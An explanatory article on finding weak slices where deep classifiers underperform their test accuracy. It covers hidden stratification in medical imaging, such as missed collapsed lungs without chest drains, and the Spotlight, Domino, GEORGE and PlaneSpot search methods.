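# Finding the Inputs on Which Deep Classifiers Do Worse Than Their Test Accuracy

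## What an average test score hides

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. It might sort photographs by the object in them, or X-rays by whether they show a disease. Developers usually judge a classifier by its test accuracy, the share of labelled test examples it gets right. A classifier with a high test accuracy can still fail often on one recognisable kind of input. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* reports signs that a popular image classifier had trouble recognising racing cars and cars photographed from the inside. Models that detect collapsed lungs often miss the condition in patients who have no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat it.

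A slice is a set of inputs that share a describable property. A weak slice is one on which a model's accuracy is clearly below its overall test accuracy. Papers also call a slice a subgroup, subpopulation or stratum, and a weak slice an error slice or blind spot. Slice discovery is the automated search for weak slices that nobody has labelled in advance.

### How a deep classifier works

A deep classifier is a neural network with many layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using adjustable multipliers called weights, and passes the results to the next layer. During training, an algorithm runs the network on labelled examples and computes a loss, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low score. The algorithm then adjusts every weight slightly to lower the average loss, and repeats the process many thousands of times.

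The last layer produces one number per class, scaled to add up to 1. The class with the highest number is the prediction, and that number is the model's confidence. The layer before it produces an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the input inside the network. In ResNet-18, a small image network common in experiments, the list has 512 entries. Similar inputs tend to have similar embeddings, and *The Spotlight* (d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues, 2021) introduced one of the early search methods based on that fact.

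Even a modest image network has millions of weights, and nobody can read through them to see where it will fail. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write that developers design the training process but almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. Many neurons respond to several unrelated features. The usual explanation, which *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) summarises, is that a network encodes more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap. Researchers have made progress in separating these features, but according to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), reverse-engineering whole computations was still limited to toy models and small fragments of larger networks. A network can also use features that a person would never think to check. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify a fish by the fingers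 of the fisherman holding it.

That leaves the model's behaviour as the main evidence. Testing it requires held-out data, meaning labelled examples that played no part in training. A deep network usually fits its training data almost perfectly, as Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) note in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, so its few mistakes there are much weaker evidence of how it will do on new inputs.

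### The arithmetic of a weak slice

Write $A$ for the model's accuracy on the whole test set and $A_S$ for its accuracy on the examples that belong to a slice $S$. The performance gap is

$$\text{gap}(S) = A - A_S,$$

and $S$ is a weak slice if the gap exceeds some margin $\varepsilon$ that the tester chooses in advance.

A model can correctly classify 9,500 of the 10,000 images in a test set and still do badly on a slice of 200 images from that set.

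| | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The slice | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| All other images | 9,800 | 9,380 | 95.7% |
| Whole test set | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95% |

The model's accuracy is 35 percentage points lower on the slice than on the other images, but this has little effect on overall accuracy. Overall accuracy is a weighted average, $A = w A_S + (1-w) A_{\text{rest}}$, where $w$ is the slice's share of the data, here only 0.02. If accuracy on the slice rose to 95.7%, matching the other images, overall accuracy would rise by 0.7 of a point. If the model got all 200 images in the slice wrong, overall accuracy would still be 93.8%.

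Sampling error makes the failure even harder to notice. By the standard formula, given in course notes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, a score of 95% on 10,000 images has a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points either way. A slice of 100 images with the same 60% accuracy would lower the overall score by less than that. For the 200-image slice, the formula gives a margin of about 7 points around the 60%, so the weakness in this example is clear once somebody knows which images to check.

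Papers differ over what to compare the slice with. Yu and colleagues compare it with the whole population, as in the formula above. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) compares it with all the data outside the slice, and uses a margin of ten points of accuracy in its experiments. The gap against the whole is $1-w$ times the gap against the rest. The two are nearly equal for a slice that makes up 2% of the data (35 points and 35.7), but for a slice that makes up half the data, the gap against the whole is only half the gap against the rest.

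Testers could avoid this problem by computing $A_S$ for every slice that matters, but they often have no record of which examples belong to a slice. Many chest X-ray collections, for instance, do not record which patients have a drain. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named the presence of such unlabelled subclasses within a class "hidden stratification" in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. They add that serious diseases are generally less common than mild ones, so the small subset that the average conceals may be the one where mistakes do the most harm. More record-keeping would solve only part of the problem. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes failures that depend on properties of the image signal itself, which clinical logs do not contain.

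### Worse than what?

The accuracy on a slice can be compared with the model's accuracy on the same class as well as with its overall accuracy. Suppose the 200 images in the example are photographs of dogs at night, and the test set holds 1,000 dogs, of which the model recognises 700. The accuracy on the slice is then 35 points below the overall accuracy but only 10 points below the model's 70% for dogs in general. Most of the 35-point gap therefore comes from the model's difficulty with dogs in general rather than with darkness.

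Such differences between classes are common. Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed (2022), in *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers*, found that under blur, noise and similar distortions, a classifier of handwritten digits had more difficulty with 3 and 9 than with 0 and 7. Some researchers define sources of error within each class. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026), for example, counts an attribute as a source of error only if images of a class that have the attribute are misclassified much more often than images of the same class that lack it.

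The model's accuracy on a group of inputs can also be compared with its confidence on them. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines a perfectly calibrated model as one whose confidence equals its chance of being right, so that out of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. If the model's confidence on each of the night-time dogs is about 0.6, it roughly matches the model's accuracy on them, and a system that refers low-confidence cases to a person would flag these images. If its confidence is about 0.95, the system would miss the same 80 mistakes. Some papers call such high-confidence errors unknown unknowns.

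Guo and colleagues found that the deep networks of 2017 were generally overconfident, but this is no longer true of all models. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested three older and three newer image models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found the newer ones underconfident on familiar data. They measured the average distance between confidence and accuracy, which is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model. ConvNeXt, one of the newer models, was more accurate than the older Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but worse calibrated (0.094 against 0.038), because its confidence was too low. On distorted or otherwise shifted images, confidence generally rose relative to accuracy, which brought most of the newer models closer to calibration and made the older ones more overconfident.

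Calibration over a whole test set is also an average, though, so it can hide poor performance on a slice, as accuracy can. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from lending. A predictor that assigns every member of a community the community's average chance of repaying a loan is perfectly calibrated over that community, but it is wrong about all the members who are well able to repay. The paper's remedy, multicalibration, requires calibration on every sufficiently large subset that a specified family of computations can pick out.

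A common and much simpler fix is temperature scaling, which adjusts all of a model's confidences with a single number. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) applies it before searching, so that the errors it finds are not just a product of poor calibration. This is a sensible precaution against general overconfidence, but one number for all inputs cannot correct overconfidence confined to a single slice.

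### Why weak slices arise

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues link poor performance on a subclass to four characteristics: rarity, a spurious cue, unreliable labels, and subtle distinguishing visual features. Eyuboglu and colleagues collected published cases from many fields and grouped them under the first three.

Rare kinds of input have little effect on training because training lowers the average loss over all examples. When errors are spread evenly, a kind of input that makes up 1% of the training examples contributes about 1% of the loss, so getting it right lowers the average only slightly. The cases that Eyuboglu and colleagues collected include speech recognition systems that did worse for African American speakers, which researchers traced to the recordings used in training, and object recognition that did worse on household items from low-income communities and non-Western countries.

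A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the label in the data without being part of what the label means. Dermatologists often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before photographing it, so in many collections ink appears more often with melanomas than with harmless moles, and models trained on these collections learned to rely on the ink. The weak slice consists of the images where the cue predicts the wrong label, namely melanomas without ink and harmless moles with it. If the test set comes from the same clinics as the training set, the cue also predicts the label there, so relying on it raises the test score.

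Wrong labels are seldom spread evenly. A class may have vague boundaries ("sandwich" may or may not include hot dogs), an automatic labelling rule may fail on images from one type of scanner, or annotators from one country may misread the street signs of another. Wrong labels in the training data teach the model wrong answers for that slice, while wrong labels in the test data cause correct predictions to be counted as mistakes and make the slice look weaker than it is.

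Subtle differences are the most straightforward of the four causes. Some hip fractures are hard to see on an X-ray, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that a model missed these more often than others. The causes also combine, as when a fracture is both faint and rare. Identifying the cause is useful because collecting more examples may help with rare cases but is unlikely to fix bad labels.

### Failures of other kinds

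Most of a model's mistakes may lie outside any weak slice. In the worked example, 420 of the 500 errors lie outside the slice, and many of them may have nothing in common. A list of a model's worst individual errors is also a poor guide to its weak slices. When d'Eon and colleagues looked at the ImageNet images with the highest loss, they saw little structure. One, labelled "pizza", showed a squirrel in a tree holding a piece of pizza. Among Amazon product reviews, the highest-loss examples were almost all mislabelled, such as a scathing review filed under four or five stars.

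Adversarial perturbations are also different from weak slices. An attacker computes a change to an image, often too small for a person to see, that flips the model's prediction. This can be done to nearly any kind of image, including those the model otherwise classifies well, whereas a weak slice consists of ordinary, unaltered inputs.

The data can also change after deployment, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner. Eyuboglu and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming that training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution, and weak slices exist even then. In practice, the two problems interact. If the slice in the worked example grew from 2% of inputs to 30%, overall accuracy would fall from 95% to 85%, even though the model and its accuracy on every slice stayed the same.

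### Low accuracy and coherence

A slice, or subset of the inputs, is a useful finding only if the model does badly on it and its members share one property that a person can name. Stanford AI Lab states these as the goals of any search method. The second goal, called coherence, is harder to achieve, but without it nobody can tell which future inputs to distrust or what new data to collect.

The demands can conflict, because low accuracy alone is easy to obtain. The 500 misclassified images from the worked example form a set with 0% accuracy, but they have nothing else in common. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) describes a less obvious problem. Suppose a model classifies 90% of images of zebras with people correctly. A search that favours errors may return only the other 10%. Those images share a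 nameable property, and a person looking at them would conclude that the model always fails on zebras with people, when it usually succeeds. The relevant accuracy is the accuracy on all images that fit the description, including those the search left out.

Choosing a group size involves the same tension. d'Eon and colleagues tried groups ranging from 0.1% to 10% of a dataset and found the smallest too selective to show a common theme and the largest too inclusive. They settled on 2% for images, where a person can scan for a theme by eye, and 5% for other data. Yu and colleagues put coherence ahead of error when judging results because, they argue, accuracy on a slice only needs to be low enough, while a slice that is easier to interpret is always more useful.

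## Expert review of model errors in medical imaging

In their 2019 study of hidden stratification, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding weak slices that the existing labels did not mark. A tester can label subclasses before looking at the model's results ("schema completion"), ask an expert to look for patterns in the model's mistakes ("error auditing"), or use a clustering algorithm to group the test images. The study's best-known finding was that one model did much worse on untreated collapsed lungs. The models in the study are now old, and other teams have since tested many newer ones for the same weakness, with mixed results.

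### Labelling subclasses in advance

The team first tried advance labelling on CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 small photographs with two levels of labels: 20 broad classes, each made up of five subclasses. They trained a network on the broad labels only and measured its accuracy on each subclass. Accuracy on the worst subclasses was more than 30 points lower than on their broad class, even though all subclasses were equally common. The team then removed 75% of the dolphin and mountain images from the training data and trained the network again. Accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, while accuracy on marine mammals as a whole fell only from 69% to 65%. When the team instead gave random labels to 25% of the mountain images, accuracy on mountains fell from 90% to 73%.

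The next test used hip X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital and a model with a sensitivity (the share of real fractures it detected) of 0.981 on 643 fractures. A radiologist sorted the fractures by location and appearance. Sensitivity was 0.900 on the 38 subtle fractures and 0.911 on the 81 cervical ones, which run through the neck of the thigh bone. Both drops were statistically significant but were based on few cases. These rates correspond to about 12 missed fractures in all, including about 7 cervical and 4 subtle ones.

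MURA, a public collection of bone and joint X-rays, labels each case only as normal or abnormal, but a radiologist later recorded the kind of abnormality. For this dataset, the study reports the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The curve plots sensitivity against the share of normal images that the model wrongly flags, as the threshold for flagging moves from strict to lenient. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen abnormal image higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

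The model's AUC on MURA was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for images with metal implants and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Degenerative disease was far more common than metal, but only 60% of its cases were originally labelled abnormal, so the model trained on many wrong labels. Metal was probably easy to detect because it is bright and sharply outlined on an X-ray. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues doubt that the poor performance on degenerative disease matters to patients, because the disease is rarely an urgent or unexpected finding.

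Advance labelling is worth doing, although it can only cover the categories its designers think of, and a new treatment can make the list out of date. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* calls for separate results by factors including patient demographics, medical characteristics and scanning equipment, and describes such results as an important requirement for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration. Even a coarse breakdown can expose a serious failure. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models that answer written questions about chest X-rays. Two of them, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and HuatuoGPT-7B, missed the collapsed lung in all 432 images that showed one.

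### Reading the errors

The chest-drain finding came from error auditing. ChestX-ray14 is a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, with labels for 14 conditions, including collapsed lung (pneumothorax). A radiologist reviewed the false alarms and misses of a network trained on this set and noticed that many of the missed collapsed lungs were in patients without a chest drain. The dataset does not record drains, so Oakden-Rayner labelled them in the test images.

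About 80% of the patients with a collapsed lung had a drain. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. When the model reported a collapsed lung, it was right 90% of the time in the group with drains and 60% in the group without, although this measure also depends on how common the condition is in each group.

Doctors insert a drain after diagnosing a collapsed lung, so a model that recognises treated cases gives them little new information. An untreated collapse can be life-threatening, and a model could help by moving X-rays that show one to the front of the queue. At the Munich hospital studied in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* (Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues, 2021), X-rays showing a collapsed lung waited an average of an hour and a half for a report, although an experienced radiologist needs only a minute or two to read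 one. The overall AUC of 0.87 mostly reflects performance on treated patients, whom such a system helps least.

The drain may not explain the whole gap. Small untreated collapses are subtle, and radiologists often miss them too, so the cases without a drain may be harder. The labels may also be wrong, because software extracted them from written radiology reports. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* cites a study in which the ChestX-ray14 labels for collapsed lung agreed with a radiologist's review only about 60% of the time. If label errors are more common among images without a drain, they could explain part of the gap.

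### Clustering the test images

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues then checked whether a simple algorithm could have found the same slices. They used k-means, which divides points into a chosen number of clusters so that each point lies close to the centre of its own cluster. They ran it on the embeddings of all the test images in one class, with two, three, four and five clusters. From each run, they took the two clusters of more than 100 images whose error rates differed most, then kept the pair whose centres were furthest apart. The table shows how common each known subclass was in those two clusters.

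| Subclass | Share of high-error cluster | Share of low-error cluster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chest drains (collapsed lung) | 17% | 84% |
| Bears (CIFAR-100 carnivores) | 36% | 6% |
| Forests (CIFAR-100 outdoor scenes) | 36% | 8% |
| Lamps (CIFAR-100 household items) | 28% | 12% |
| Degenerative disease (MURA) | 12% | 8% |
| Metal implants (MURA) | 29% | 26% |

The algorithm separated the drain cases clearly. It failed on MURA, even though the model's AUC was 0.22 higher for metal than for degenerative disease. Clustering can separate only subclasses that lie apart in the embedding, and subclasses with very different performance may still lie close together. In the successful cases, the team also had the advantage of already knowing which subclasses to count. Someone starting from the clusters alone would still have had to look at the images and notice the drains. Later algorithms group embeddings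 in more elaborate ways, and researchers have also run automated searches on patient data.

### Later tests of the chest-drain result

An AUC depends on the negative images as well as the positive ones. Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues in Munich used this to separate the effect of a chest tube from the effect of the size of the lung collapse. In *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* (2022), they ran CheXNet, a network trained on ChestX-ray14, on 6,258 X-rays of patients lying on their backs. Annotators had recorded the width of each collapse and whether the image showed a chest tube.

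CheXNet's AUC was 0.875 when only the patients with a collapsed lung had tubes. It fell when only the patients without a collapsed lung had them, to 0.593 for collapses under 1 cm wide, 0.483 for those of 1 to 2 cm and 0.550 for those over 2 cm. CheXNet did little better than guessing even on the widest untreated collapses, so small size cannot explain the failure. The second comparison is deliberately harsh, since only 13% of the patients without a collapsed lung had a tube. But CheXNet also did poorly on 563 upright X-rays from the emergency department, none of which showed tubes. Its AUC was 0.719, against 0.964 for a panel of radiology residents and 0.837 for residents from other specialties.

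Rueckel and colleagues, a team from the same hospital and the manufacturer Siemens Healthineers, tried to fix the problem by training the model on the location of the collapsed area, which annotators outlined in the training images. A version trained with outlines on 47% of its positive images had an AUC of 0.767 for cases with tubes and 0.601 for cases without. The final version, with outlines on all of them, scored 0.892 and 0.831, which cut the gap from about 0.17 to 0.06. The outlines may not account for all of the improvement, because the final version was also trained on images from additional hospitals.

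The same weakness appears in models that learn in other ways. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six models that learn by matching X-rays with text. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, five of them scored 0.09 to 0.30 higher on images with drains. The sixth, CXR-CLIP, did not, but on another dataset it could not detect collapsed lungs at all (its AUC was 0.45, where 0.5 is chance). *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (Li, Dapamede and colleagues, 2025) examined eight large pretrained image models and concluded that they too used chest tubes as a shortcut. In that study's data, 74% of the patients with a collapsed lung had a tube, compared with 11% of the others.

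These follow-ups are not fully independent because they all rely on images from the same source. Sourget and colleagues measured the drain effect on ChestX-ray14 images, and Li and colleagues used a collection of images from the same source. CheXNet was tested on images from Munich but trained on ChestX-ray14. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that the problem is not limited to one dataset, because it reports the same pattern in CheXpert, a separate public collection.

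Years after the discovery, researchers still have to work around missing drain labels. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) trained a second network to detect drains in CheXpert and discarded the images on which it was unsure. That network had an AUC of 0.84, measured on only 60 images. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) built a detector that was 97.1% accurate on ChestX-ray14 images. Any mistakes such detectors make will make the measured difference between treated and untreated patients less reliable.

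### Commercial software

Two tests of commercial products found no such weakness. *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (Seah, Tang and colleagues, 2021) examined Annalise CXR, a product trained to recognise 124 findings, including chest drains. Three specialist radiologists labelled each of the 2,557 test cases. For ordinary collapsed lungs, the AUC was 0.981 overall and 0.986 among patients without a drain. The lowest AUC was 0.968, for patients who were not upright. Position was the only one of the four tested characteristics that the training labels did not cover. This fits the idea that explicit labels protect against this kind of failure, but collapsed lungs are also harder to see in patients lying down.

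The manufacturer funded the study and employed most of its authors, although one author, Oakden-Rayner, declared no competing interests. The test cases came from the same population as the training data. Seah and colleagues removed patients with drains from both sides of the comparison, so they did not run the harsher Munich test, in which only the patients without a collapsed lung have tubes.

An independent study at the University of Tokyo Hospital had a stronger reference standard. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026) tested Fujifilm's CXR-AID on X-rays of patients who had also had a CT scan within six hours. They used the scan to establish whether the lung had collapsed, counting each side of the chest separately. The software detected 34 of the 50 collapses with a chest tube (68%) and 42 of the 64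 without one (66%). With so few cases, a real difference of 15 points in either direction is still possible, but a gap as large as CheXNet's would probably have shown. The size of the collapse mattered much more than the presence of a tube. Sensitivity was 97% for collapses wider than 35 mm and 45% for smaller ones, after adjustment for repeated images of the same patients.

*Analysis of Line and Tube Detection Performance* (Tang, Seah and colleagues, 2023) tested Annalise CXR again, this time on whether it could tell if a catheter, feeding tube or breathing tube was in the right place. Because the question was different, the study neither confirms nor contradicts the chest-drain result. The software detected the devices almost perfectly, with AUCs above 0.99, and judged their position with AUCs of 0.86 to 0.91. It did worst on badly placed catheters that enter through the arm, with an AUC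 of 0.79. That figure is based on only 23 cases, and its confidence interval, 0.66 to 0.89, includes the scores for catheters in the neck and below the collarbone.

### The limits of reading errors

Tang and colleagues also reviewed the software's mistakes by hand. They describe ten badly placed breathing tubes that the software missed, all in patients who also had a feeding tube or an endoscope in place, and suggest that the second device may have confused the model. But patients with breathing tubes often have feeding tubes as well. If nearly all the patients whose breathing tubes the software judged correctly also had a second device, the pattern would not be evidence that the device caused the errors. A reviewer has to compare the errors with the correct predictions, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did when they labelled drains throughout the test set and calculated the AUC for each group.

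Error auditing can find a problem that nobody had thought to label, as it did with the drains. But it works only if the reviewer notices the pattern, and a radiologist is more likely to spot a drain than a faint difference in image processing. A rare subclass may contribute only two or three errors, too few to stand out even if the model gets every such case wrong. An audit also gives no estimate of how many weak slices the reviewer missed, so finding none is weak evidence that the model has none.

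## Algorithms that search held-out data for weak regions

Search algorithms go through the held-out data and pick out a few groups of inputs on which the model does badly. A reviewer then examines those groups and tries to name what the inputs in each group have in common.

The search is simplest when the data come in a table with named columns, such as age, nationality and income. A program can select the rows that meet a condition, such as "nationality = Peruvian", and compute the model's accuracy on them. Eyuboglu and colleagues list SliceFinder (2019) and SliceLine (2021) among the methods for this kind of data. The condition that defines each slice also describes it. However, the number of possible conditions makes the search difficult. A table with ten columns and five possible values in each allows about 60 million, since a condition can fix each column at one value or ignore it.

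Images, sound recordings and free text have no such columns, and the colour of a single pixel reveals little about what a photograph shows. Methods for these data search the embeddings instead.

### The common recipe

Most of the methods follow the same steps:

1. Run every held-out example through a neural network and record its embedding.
2. Optionally, compress each embedding into fewer numbers.
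3. Group examples whose embeddings lie close together.
4. Rank the groups by how badly the model does on them, and show the worst ones to a person.

The method relies on similar inputs having similar embeddings. d'Eon and colleagues point out that this similarity emerges from training rather than by design, and that researchers do not yet understand how it varies with the network's architecture and training method.

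The methods differ mainly in how they use the model's errors. Plain k-means, which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used, ignores errors when forming clusters, so a weak slice can be split among several clusters or hidden in a large one with good average accuracy. Most later methods use the errors to define the groups.

### Spotlight

Spotlight, the method of d'Eon and colleagues, looks for one region at a time. It needs each example's embedding $x_i$, taken from the classifier's last hidden layer, and its loss $\ell_i$. A spotlight is a ball in the space of embeddings, with a centre $\mu$ and a precision $\tau$ that sets how narrow it is. Each example receives a weight

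$$k_i = \max(1 - \tau \lVert x_i - \mu \rVert^2,\ 0).$$

The weight is 1 at the centre, falls as the squared distance grows, and reaches 0 at a squared distance of $1/\tau$. The algorithm looks for the centre and precision that give the highest weighted average loss, provided that the weights add up to at least a chosen size $S$:

$$\max_{\mu,\,\tau}\ \sum_i \frac{k_i}{\sum_j k_j}\,\ell_i \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_i k_i \ge S.$$

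A case with four examples and $\tau = 1$ shows the calculation.

| Squared distance from centre | Weight | Loss | Weight × loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Total | 2.25 | 4.7 | 3.7 |

The weighted loss is 3.7 / 2.25 = 1.64, compared with a plain mean of 1.18 for the four examples. Raising $\tau$ to 4 would leave only the first example in the spotlight and increase the weighted loss to 2.0. Without a minimum size, the search could always maximize the weighted loss by shrinking the spotlight to the single worst example. With a minimum size of $S = 2$ and the same centre, the narrowest spotlight allowed has $\tau = 4/3$ and a weighted loss of 1.70.

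The algorithm replaces the strict size limit with a penalty that grows as the total weight approaches $S$. It starts with a region that covers the whole dataset and narrows it over 5,000 small steps. d'Eon and colleagues first tried a penalty that applied only once the region was too small, but with it the search often got stuck on poor solutions.

To find another region, the algorithm lowers the loss of each example according to its weight in the region just found,

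$$\ell_i' = \left(1 - \frac{k_i}{\max_j k_j}\right)\ell_i,$$

and runs again. In the four-example case, the losses become 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, so the same region now has much less to offer. The user repeats this until the new regions have low loss or no visible theme. d'Eon and colleagues report three to five regions for each dataset.

### What Spotlight found

The team's most detailed example used FairFace, a collection of 100,000 face photographs with crowd-sourced labels for perceived age, race and gender. They trained a ResNet-18 to predict the gender label and ran Spotlight on the validation images, with $S$ set to 2% of them. The average loss in the spotlight was 0.70, about the same as for a classifier that gave both genders a 50% chance for every face.

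The five spotlights looked quite different from one another. They contained, in order:

- faces in profile or badly framed
- young children, many of them Asian
- shadowed or partly covered faces
- dark-skinned faces in poor light
- Asian faces.

Spotlight did not use the age and race labels, but the researchers could use them afterwards to confirm that the model did worse on Black people and on the very young and very old. No label existed for profile views or shadows, so only the search could have found those groups. The evidence for them is weaker because it rests on the researchers' interpretation of the images.

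On ImageNet, the spotlights tended to contain several classes that the model confused with one another. One contained people at work, where it was unclear whether the label should name the person, the task or an object. Others contained tools, dogs, and green plants, often with an animal hiding among them. The scenes of people at work may reflect ImageNet's rule of one label per image as much as a weakness in the model. D'Eon and colleagues suggest switching to a classifier that can assign several labels.

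The clearest result came from text. The team ran Spotlight on 20,000 Amazon reviews to test a publicly available model that classifies reviews as positive or negative. Reading the reviews in each region revealed little, so the team listed the words that were unusually common there. In the first region these were "que", "est", "como" and other Spanish words. The model was trained only on English sentences, and it consistently classified Spanish reviews as negative. A second region held long-winded reviews of novels, and a third held reviews that mentioned returns and customer service. The model confidently classified the customer-service reviews as negative even when the customer was pleased.

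Other results were less convincing. On the MovieLens film-ratings dataset, one region consisted mostly of prolific users' ratings of three- to four-star action and adventure films, and the model was simply uncertain which rating each user would give. On a reading-comprehension test, the spotlights picked out questions on packet switching and civil disobedience, the two topics with the highest loss, but showed little other structure. On 6,000 chest X-rays, they picked out images with a letter "R" at the side and images with very high contrast, but both were also easy to spot in a plain list of the worst errors. d'Eon and colleagues had no training in radiology, so they could not interpret the other X-ray groups.

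### Domino

Spotlight treats all high losses alike, so one region can mix false alarms with misses. Domino (Eyuboglu and colleagues) divides all the data into clusters at once and favors clusters that each contain a single kind of error.

The embeddings usually come from CLIP, a separate network trained on 400 million image-text pairs to place matching images and phrases close together. This also allows Domino to suggest a phrase for each cluster. If an embedding has more than about 256 numbers, Domino first reduces it to 128 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most.

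The obvious way to bring in errors would be to attach each example's loss to its embedding as one more number and then cluster as usual. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that this often missed weak slices, probably because one number has little effect among so many. They used a mixture model instead. It assumes that each example belongs to one of $\bar{k}$ hidden clusters, and that each cluster $S_j$ has

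- a share of the data, $P(S_j)$
- a bell-shaped distribution of embeddings, $P(z \mid S_j)$
- a distribution of true labels, $P(y \mid S_j)$
- a distribution of the classifier's predictions, $P(\hat{y} \mid S_j)$.

The algorithm adjusts all of these to maximise the log-likelihood

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{j=1}^{\bar{k}} P(S_j)\, P(z_i \mid S_j)\, P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\, P(\hat{y}_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}.$$

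It does this by alternating between calculating how likely each example is to belong to each cluster and refitting the clusters to match those probabilities.

The exponent $\gamma$ controls how much labels and predictions count relative to the embedding. Suppose clusters A and B are equally common, and a false alarm's embedding is ten times as likely under A as under B. Its combination of label and prediction has a probability of 0.5 under A and 0.9 under B. With $\gamma = 0$, only the embedding counts, and the odds are 10 to 1 for A. With $\gamma = 1$, they fall to 5.6 to 1 for A. With $\gamma = 10$, the value that Eyuboglu and colleagues used, they are about 36 to 1 for B. A high $\gamma$ therefore yields clusters with more uniform errors, but their members may look less alike. The team advises users to lower $\gamma$ when slices seem incoherent and raise it when the classifier does well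 on them.

Domino's slices also depend on how its clusters are initialized. Starting from ordinary k-means clusters produced slices that mixed errors with correct predictions, so Domino starts each cluster with examples that nearly all have the same true label and the same prediction. It uses 25 clusters, which is about six for each of the four combinations of label and prediction in a two-class problem. A six-class problem has 36 combinations, too many for 25 clusters to cover.

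Domino's clusters cover all the data, so many of them contain mostly correct predictions. Domino returns the clusters whose distribution of predictions differs most from their distribution of labels. This works well for clusters with one kind of error, but it would overlook a cluster that is half false positives and half false negatives, because the two distributions match even though every prediction is wrong. Domino makes such clusters less likely by starting each cluster from a single combination of label and prediction.

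### Clustering within a class

GEORGE is older than both methods. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) introduced it to deal with hidden stratification. GEORGE searches each class separately. It compresses the embeddings from the classifier's last hidden layer with UMAP, which tries to keep neighbouring points close together, and then clusters them.

Sohoni and colleagues give a reason to expect this to work. If two subclasses of one class had the same distribution of embeddings, the classifier would be equally accurate on both, because its prediction depends only on the embedding. A gap in accuracy therefore means the distributions differ, and a larger gap requires a larger difference.

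A difference in accuracy between two subclasses guarantees only a limited difference between their embeddings. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of one subclass and 70% of another. Embeddings from the first must then fall on the correct side of the decision boundary 20 percentage points more often, but the two distributions could still overlap by up to 80%. A clustering algorithm can easily miss a difference of that size, which may partly explain why k-means failed to separate metal implants from degenerative disease in the MURA images.

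To address this problem, GEORGE can cluster on the part of the embedding that points across the decision boundary, where a difference in accuracy has to appear. It is also designed to keep small clusters, because Sohoni and colleagues noticed that standard algorithms often merged small groups into larger ones, even when they were well separated. The small groups were often the rare subclasses with low accuracy. GEORGE chooses the number of clusters with the silhouette score, which is high when points lie much closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. It then splits the data more finely, keeps the small clusters that the coarser split missed, and discards those that seem spurious.

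GEORGE was meant to improve accuracy on weak subclasses as well as find them. After clustering, it trains a new classifier to minimise the loss on the worst cluster. Accuracy on the worst cluster was an imperfect estimate of accuracy on the worst true subclass, but on average it was off by less than half as much as overall accuracy was.

Searching within classes limits what GEORGE can find. When d'Eon and colleagues ran it on FairFace, it found six clusters, and the images in the three with the highest loss had little in common beyond their gender label. It failed completely on ImageNet because the validation set has only 50 images per class. It also cannot return a slice that covers several classes, such as the images of people at work that Spotlight found.

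PlaneSpot, by Plumb and colleagues, also works within a class but compresses the embeddings further, using scvis, a technique first used to identify cell types, to reduce each one to two dimensions. It rescales these two coordinates and adds a third, the model's confidence in the true class multiplied by a weight $w$. With only three coordinates, the confidence has far more influence than a loss value would have among hundreds of embedding coordinates. PlaneSpot then fits Gaussian clusters to the three coordinates and chooses their number with the Bayesian information criterion, a formula that rewards a close fit and penalises extra clusters.

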